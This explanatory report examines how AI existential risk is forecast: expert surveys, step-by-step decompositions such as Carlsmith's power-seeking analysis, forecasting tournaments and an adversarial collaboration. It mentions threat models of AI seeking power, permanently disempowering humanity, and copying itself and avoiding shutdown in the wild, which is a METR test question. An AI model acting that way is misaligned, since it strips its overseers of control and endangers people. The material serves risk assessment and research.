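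McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.025$). They measured a larger advantage for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but it was not statistically significant.

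Even a ninefold gain leaves the amount of information small. Their best question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, provided 6.34% of the information of a perfect clue, and the best of the popular questions provided 0.28%. The example above shows why the figures are so low. The forecaster's estimate would rise fivefold after the warning event, but the expected improvement in Brier score from learning the answer is under 2% of the maximum.

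A more basic limit is that the study recorded only how eight people expected to change their minds, often based on very quick judgements. Nobody yet knows whether they will update as they said, but the 2030 questions will provide a check. If a forecaster's warning events happen and the estimate doesn't move, that will be good evidence that the estimate never depended on them. The study also could not separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of prior opinion, because the specialists who took part were highly worried and the superforecasters fairly sceptical.

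### Breaking the probability into steps

A forecaster can also divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate each one and multiply. The best-known example for AI is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, meaning systems that try to gain and keep power in ways their designers did not intend. Carlsmith asked for the probability that, by 2070, all of the following would happen, each estimate assuming that the earlier steps had already occurred:

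| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

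The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* notes that there is no published account of which steps had changed.

Reviewers then put their own numbers into the same six steps. The philosopher David Thorstad got 0.00002%, while Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, got more than 77%. Their results differ by a factor of nearly four million, so breaking the forecast into steps does not produce agreement, even between people who have read the same report.

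Splitting a forecast into steps can show where people disagree, which a single number can't. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in an essay contest, reports a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey adapted Carlsmith's steps and assumed that somebody invents AI with general human-level abilities. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7% for the whole sample and 29.6% for the experts. Most of that gap comes from the step asking whether a harmful system would grow powerful enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the whole sample put at 57% and the experts at 76%. If the experts had also given 57% for that step, their overall figure would have been about 22%.

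The survey also asked for the overall probability directly, and the experts' average was 39.1%, almost ten percentage points higher than the product of the probabilities they gave for each step. The economist admits that some of the questions were ambiguous, and the experts chose to take part rather than being sampled, so neither figure is strong evidence of what experts in general think. Still, the gap suggests that people's overall impressions don't quite match their detailed reasoning.

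The economist derives a "best estimate" of only 1.6% from the same survey by treating each step as uncertain over a wide range. Suppose that catastrophe requires two steps, and that each has a probability of either 1% or 99%, with equal chances. In three of the four combinations, at least one step is nearly impossible and the risk is below 1%. In the fourth, it is 98%. We would probably be living in a low-risk world, yet the average risk would be 25%. A forecaster would expect the best score under a proper scoring rule by reporting that average, and it is also the right figure for calculating expected losses. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, widening them without changing each step's average probability leaves the overall average unchanged. The economist's result is better evidence that it would be worth finding out whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world than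 that the overall probability is 1.6%.

How a forecaster breaks the question into steps can affect the estimate more than anything the forecaster knows about AI. If catastrophe requires six steps, a forecaster who is unsure about them and gives each a 50% chance will put the probability of catastrophe at about 2%. If the same forecaster lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe comes out at about 98%. A long list of requirements lowers the estimated probability of the outcome that depends on them, particularly when people hesitate to give any step more than 80% or 90%. Leaving out some of the ways the outcome could happen also lowers the estimate, whether those are other paths to disaster or ways to survive that nobody thought of. A forecaster can guard against this by making the estimate both ways, once from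 the steps to catastrophe and once from the steps to survival, and checking whether the answers agree.

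## What surveys of AI researchers report

Few people estimate the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Most of the figures that governments hear come from surveys in which researchers ask AI specialists for the overall probability directly. As early as 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked some of them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Later surveys used percentages instead of words, but specialists still disagree about as much.

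### The AI Impacts surveys

The figures that journalists and officials quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts did not publish that fourth round until September 2026.

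Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors first reported the 2023 results in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and later published them in a peer-reviewed journal. They asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents saw different versions of the question. Among the 1,321 people who answered this version, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

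The gap between the two averages comes from a minority with very high answers. If ten respondents said 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the median, or middle of the sorted list, would be 5%. The mean would be 16.4%, nearly the same as in the real survey, and the two highest answers would make up almost three quarters of the total. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 10.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

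The real answers were just as lopsided. The psychologist Julian Kauk went back to the raw data and reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. So a newspaper can correctly say that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%, while a campaigner can correctly say that the average is about one in six. The mean is the better guide to expected losses if every respondent is equally likely to be right. But that is a big assumption, since an answer of 100% adds twenty times as much to the mean as an answer of 5%.

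Wording also matters. Grace and her co-authors used three close variants in 2023:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but the groups were large and the median still doubled. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine and so makes it seem more likely, an effect psychologists have long known about. Adding the deadline did not change the median. Either respondents expect nearly all of the danger to fall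 within a century, or many of them ignored the date.

In a fourth question, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst category was again 5%. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. Optimists and pessimists also hedged. For example, 59% of the respondents who thought bad outcomes were likelier than good ones gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

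### The fourth round

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a detailed account of the results by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the fourth-round figures for the version of the question without a deadline or a named cause. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, so a headline saying that AI researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled in a year would be describing only the median.

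The distribution of answers explains most of the difference. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three variants, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median is therefore 10% by a margin of about one percentage point of respondents. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so if a few dozen respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would probably have stayed at 5%. Researchers do seem to have become more concerned, but by much less than the doubled median suggests.

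The same survey has a more striking example of the effect of wording. AI Impacts asks when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the first round, then 2059, then 2047, and 2042 in the fourth. But the fourth-round answer for when machines would be able to take over every occupation was 2098. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why, though differences in definition and phrasing may explain part of the gap. People with firm views about the future of AI would not give answers that depend this much on phrasing.

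We also can't infer from a high probability what policy a respondent wants. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Asked about harms over the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI helping to spread false information, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance when asked and still not think of it first. It is hard to say whether that makes the 10% less sincere, but it does suggest that many respondents came up with a number because the survey asked for one.

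### The people who did not reply

For the fourth round of its survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading venues in 2023. It got 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, compared with about 15% in 2023. It kept 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

Those rates leave a lot of room for error. If the 90% who didn't reply to the fourth survey would have given an average of 3%, the average for everyone invited would be

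$$0.10 \times 18.3\% + 0.90 \times 3\% \approx 4.5\%$$

If the researchers who did not respond would have given 30%, the overall figure would be about 29%. Neither case is especially likely, but we can't tell from a low response rate alone which way the error runs. Critics commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 round, suspected that researchers who see no danger would not bother to fill in a questionnaire about it. One defender replied that the 15% response rate did not seriously undermine the main conclusions. AI Impacts also paid its respondents, which gave people without strong opinions about extinction a reason to take part. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that critics have underrated how robust those methods are, partly because the write-up of the 2022 round was terse.

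The same defender also pointed out that respondents are experts in machine learning, but very few of them have thought at length about its long-term effects. Even a survey that reached all 19,874 researchers would therefore collect mostly first impressions, though it would be an excellent record of what the field thinks. Portfolio adds that the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list, so their staff are probably underrepresented, and that the answers were already more than 18 months old when they came out.

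### Worried people study risk, and unworried people build AI

Response rates matter most when they differ between groups with different opinions. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey illustrates this because they invited four groups and reported each group's results separately. They asked people to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to give a probability that its long-run effect would be an existential catastrophe.

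| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The average for all respondents was 18%. But the two groups with the highest estimates, whose conferences Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, were also the most likely to reply. Weighting each group by the number invited rather than the number who replied lowers the average to about 12%. Müller and Bostrom also told invitees that the results would go into Bostrom's book on superintelligence, which may have attracted people who already took the subject seriously.

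An event at Harvard University in March 2026 is a more extreme case. Nate Soares, whose own estimate from Carlsmith's six steps was above 77%, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then took questions from the moderator, physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave to AI Impacts' question before and after the event. The average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, about three times the mean of the AI researchers in 2023.

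The question's design, as well as self-selection, helps explain the high estimates. Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which should push estimates up. They also offered seven ranges to choose from, and the middle one, 40% to 60%, was an easy choice for anybody who was unsure. Only one range lay below 5%, whereas roughly half of the AI researchers had answered 5% or less. Another question allows a cleaner comparison because several polls used identical wording. Of the 89 people at the event, 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some of that gap may reflect the passing of time, but people who choose to spend an evening hearing that AI will kill everyone are clearly not typical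 of voters or Harvard undergraduates.

After the event the average was 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion. An hour of argument moved the newcomers' estimates by 12 percentage points on average, which suggests that people hold such estimates loosely but doesn't show whether the new estimates were more accurate.

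Critics of AI safety research make this complaint more broadly. They argue that people who think AI might kill everyone go into the study of extinction risk, so a survey of that field mostly reflects who joined it. This is right but incomplete, because sceptics select themselves too. People who think the technology is likely to end in disaster have a reason not to spend a career building it, so AI researchers as a group may lean towards low estimates. Kestin and Soares make the same point about the AI Impacts respondents.

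The two effects can be large. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 100 start out believing that the risk is 50% and 900 that it is 1%, for an average of 5.9%. If half of the worried students and 1% of the others go on to study AI risk, that field has 59 members, and their average estimate is about 42.5%. If 1% of the worried students and 10% of the others go on to build AI, there are 91 builders, and their average estimate is about 1.5%. The two averages differ by a factor of almost 30 because of who entered each field, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

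Self-selection therefore can't justify trusting one profession over the other. Nor does it make anyone's estimate wrong, because people may have chosen the work after looking carefully at the evidence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they enter a field and follow them for years.

Interviews with insiders have the same problem. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and called that an absurdly high number. But according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those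 with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI laboratory pays her.

### A million deaths or a hundred billion dollars

The surveys described so far ask about extinction or something close to it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists about much smaller disasters in the five years from late 2025 to late 2030. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. According to *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, in the trade publication IDM, the participants came from 37 countries and from government, civil society, universities and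 industry.

The participants considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons, and divided their probability among five levels of severity. The lowest was negligible harm. "Substantial" harm meant up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Harm was "catastrophic" if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did civilisation-scale damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

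The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within the five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, ranked highest at 21.5%, and races between developers were at 16.6%. In a second scenario with pragmatic safety measures, all 24 risks were above 5%, and five, including inequality and unemployment, stayed above 10%.

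These numbers are far higher than most extinction forecasts, but the study's threshold for catastrophe is far lower. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. An AI-driven financial crash or a very bad computer worm could count as a catastrophe in this study without killing anybody. The panel's 21.5% is therefore not comparable to AI Impacts' 10%, which is a forecast of the end of humanity.

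Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other problems with the scale. The thresholds for different harms may not be equally severe, since a permanent worldwide dictatorship could easily be worse than a million deaths. Participants may have had different harms in mind, and small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

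The 18 risks also can't be combined as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had a 10% chance, treating them as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe ($1 - 0.9^{18}$), but it would count some disasters twice. The figures imply only that the panel's chance of some AI catastrophe by late 2030 should be at least 21.5%.

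The Delphi method has advantages over a one-off questionnaire, because people who misread a question can correct themselves and everyone sees other people's reasons. It also makes the final answers less independent. When participants see the group's view and move towards it, the narrower spread may reflect better understanding or deference, and readers can't tell which from the results alone.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

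The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which follows, over several years, the same several hundred experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research. The institute puts many of the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Participants forecast specific quantities and events and give their reasons, and many of the questions will resolve soon enough for the institute to score the forecasts.

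The Forecasting Research Institute asks more exact questions than a general one about doom. In the spring of 2026 it asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The institute also asks for conditional forecasts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* looks at the world's ten largest economies. An established index of democracy rates two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expects that number to stay roughly the same. If AI progress is rapid, however, the experts see about a 25% chance that two more will have become authoritarian by 2040.

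The panellists' reasons show how the same fact can support opposite forecasts. Asked when a government would first restrict the release of an AI model, some pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. They took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that a restriction would soon follow. Others argued that if companies hold models back themselves, governments have less need to act.

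On the pace of progress, LEAP's experts expect more than the public does and less than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Portfolio reports that the public forecast less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. (The experts' early forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly been too low.)

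LEAP has also asked panellists to predict what the panel itself will say later. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. There is no agreed test for "rapid" progress, so a panel vote gives LEAP a way to settle the question. Such forecasts are easy to misreport, and a report on the results presented the forecast shares as though they were the probabilities that the experts gave to each scenario.

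The share of the panel that a panellist expects to choose an answer can differ greatly from the probability that the panellist gives that answer. Suppose a panellist expects 25% of the panel to choose "rapid". This person may be certain that progress will be moderate and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Or the person may think there is a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 75% chance that nobody does. Both would write down 25%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance and the second gives it one in four. An official who read the early report could not have known which of these the experts meant, or that their answers were ambiguous.

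### Asking language models

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' 2023 question, word for word. He asked each model five times at every available reasoning setting, without web access. At default settings, the models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human answers varied five times as much.

The models learned from much the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 more experts would be. That text includes published surveys of AI researchers, possibly with the question Kauk asked, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train their models in how to discuss sensitive subjects. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on the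 risk that doesn't exist among people.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared sources use up the benefit of numbers. If the errors of any two of $n$ estimates have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them all is worth only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. At a correlation of 0.1 it is still fewer than ten. Nobody knows the true correlation for this question, but the models' common training makes a low one hard to believe.

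Two of Kauk's results don't fit the idea that the models just repeat an average. The more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the models' ranges. Kauk allows that newer models might have some information about their own abilities, but says that his data can't show this. Researchers could test it by training models without any published estimates and checking whether they still give 10%.

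The researchers' median could be right even though they disagree widely, and the models' close agreement is no evidence that they are accurate. Surveys can establish what a group believes, how widely its members differ and whether their opinions are changing, which a government may need to know. They can't show how often events the group calls 10% likely happen. AI Impacts' latest figure is the median answer from the one in ten researchers who replied.

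## What forecasting tournaments and structured debates found

Survey respondents answer once and don't have to defend their answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, argued with people who disagreed, and could revise their forecasts. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general.

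Ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to this subject. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find short-run events that are good proxies for long-run ones. The tournament that followed a few months later rewarded explanations as well as forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

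Participants first answered alone. They then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. In the fourth, the merged teams read other teams' reasoning before everyone gave a final forecast. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis that draws on the results, reports that the tournament had 59 questions and that participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

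*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants had an incentive to forecast accurately and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

At the end, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, also gives the medians for AI alone. The expert figures in the two AI rows below come only from the AI specialists.

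| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Expert figure divided by superforecaster figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, including nuclear and biological ones, though the gap was largest for AI. So some of that gap probably has nothing to do with AI and may reflect who chooses to study disasters.

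Both groups thought an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors. The AI specialists' median forecasts imply roughly a one-in-four chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' imply a little under one in five. These figures are rough because they come from dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe, and the two medians may come from different people. Most of the eightfold gap on extinction therefore comes from disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, rather than about how bad one would be.

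The groups' short-run expectations were much closer together. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that forecasters' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had no significant correlation with their views on long-run risk.

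After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed about the risk of extinction almost as much as before, even though the organisers had given each a reason to persuade the other.

### Explanations for the failure to converge

Rosenberg and colleagues quote several readers and participants who thought people had not engaged enough with one another. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people underrated AI, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed. Damien Laird recalled that comments and chat messages declined as the tournament went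 on.

These complaints seem plausible given the workload. Someone who spent forty hours on 59 questions had about forty minutes for each, including reading, arguing and up to four rounds of forecasts.

Recruitment is another possible explanation. The organisers advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website whose users worry about AI more than most people do. Their notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked volunteers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. The experts who joined ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories to graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks. A different group of experts might well have started from a different median. But recruitment explains where the groups began better than why they stayed there, unless the organisers happened to choose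 people who were unusually reluctant to change their minds.

The incentives were also weak on the most important questions. A prize of $1,000 payable in 2100 was worth about $22 in 2022 at a 5% discount rate, and most participants would not live to collect it. Reciprocal scoring pays much sooner, but it rewards participants for knowing what other people think. Rewarding persuasive explanations has a similar problem, because organisers can check whether an explanation made readers more accurate on a question that resolves within two years, but on extinction by 2100 they can only see whether readers changed their forecasts.

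Two outside reviewers assessed the tournament's original report for The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes evaluations of research. *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) appeared at the end of July 2024, and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) followed three days later. The *International Journal of Forecasting* has since published a version of the results. Reviewers can examine the sampling, incentives and statistics, but they know no more than the participants about what will happen by 2100.

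### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

The complaint about engagement was the easiest to test. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would bring them closer together.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 "sceptics" who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They also chose 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the risk above 10%, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned group and approved others. Several people in that group also had strong public forecasting records.

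This selection guaranteed a large gap. The researchers also did not seek out people between 1% and 10%, the range that includes the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts surveys. At least two participants started in that range anyway. The 22 participants are therefore useful for studying how the two camps reason, but not for estimating how common each view is.

The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute paid them by the hour.

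Everyone made forecasts about the same outcome, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The definition required either human extinction or at least a million years with a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and productive would not count, although many writers on AI risk would call it an existential catastrophe. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on podcast debates about AI, sorts such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The shared definition should have removed most of the definitional disputes among the forecasters.

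The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median concerned participant began at 25% and ended at 20%. Even this small convergence owes a good deal to the news. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public had begun to pay attention. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave the policy response as their reason, and one of these had dropped from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover, and the sixth gave no explanation. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. (A sixth went up only to correct a typing error.)

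The likelihood ratio gives an idea of how far apart they still were. For a sceptic at 0.12% to reach 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't:

$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.0012/0.9988} \approx 208$$

Eight weeks of discussion multiplied the median sceptic's odds by 1.2.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written. Both groups recorded, for example, that sceptics think killing everybody is very hard and distrust long theoretical arguments without real cases, and that concerned people think nobody knows how to align advanced AI and that competition makes companies careless. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with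 the other group. A few people still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without understanding it well. Still, Alexander's explanation fits this study less well than it fits the tournament.

In one pair of opposing arguments, the sceptics said that many separate things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group said that many separate things must go right for it to survive. As the earlier six-step examples showed, the first framing lowers the estimated risk and the second raises it, so people who reason carefully from different framings can still reach very different estimates.

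The groups also began from different past cases. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end unlikely. The concerned group noted that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones such as large mammals often die out. Neither group could refute the other's choice of cases. The concerned group was also willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated.

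Participants in this format fairly often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their academic opponents, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run experiments together, while the AI forecasters had only arguments and each other's estimates.

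Even if the participants had converged, their agreement would not have shown that they were right. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Karger, who helped run both projects, says that the experts and the accurate forecasters in the tournament "might both be wrong". He wanted to make explicit the probabilities that policy debates already assume.

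### The search for cruxes

The collaboration's other task was to find cruxes, which are questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the researchers wrote up about 11 of them as questions and asked participants for ten-minute forecasts. They then tightened the wording of the most promising ones and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. In total, 33 questions received the quick forecasts and four received the longer ones.

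For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers then worked out the probability of catastrophe that each person's forecast implied if the event did not happen.

They scored each question in two ways. One score measures how much a person should expect to learn from the answer. The other measures how much closer together or further apart two people should expect their views to be afterwards. A question can score well on the first and badly on the second if the answer would move one person a lot and the other not at all.

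The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For about 40% of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned person, some version of this question was expected to close more of the gap between them than any other.

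Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the abilities, Blake would barely move, to 0.22%, but Yael would go up to 30.5%, and the gap would *widen* to about 30 points. If METR had found nothing by the deadline, Yael would come down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. The pair's combined forecast gave a positive finding a 22% chance. On the published calculation, the expected gap is 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%. (Weighting the two rounded gaps directly gives 21.7, so the true reduction may be a little smaller.)

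The best crux found in two months of work would thus narrow the gap of more than twenty percentage points by about one. Most of that narrowing would come from the concerned group lowering its forecasts if nothing alarming happened.

The next table gives the medians for several events. Before considering any of these events, the typical concerned participant put the probability of AI catastrophe at about 25%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.1%.

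| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
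| Two major powers declare war and stay at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The United States economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would lower its forecast of catastrophe from 25% to 6% if the alignment researchers became calmer, while the median sceptic would not change their forecast in response. The sceptics would raise theirs tenfold if superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is a sensible one, that trusted people who change their minds have probably seen something new. But a group whose members all wait for one another may be slow to react to evidence. The researchers also say that motives other than accuracy may keep people from changing their minds,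 which this study's design could not measure.

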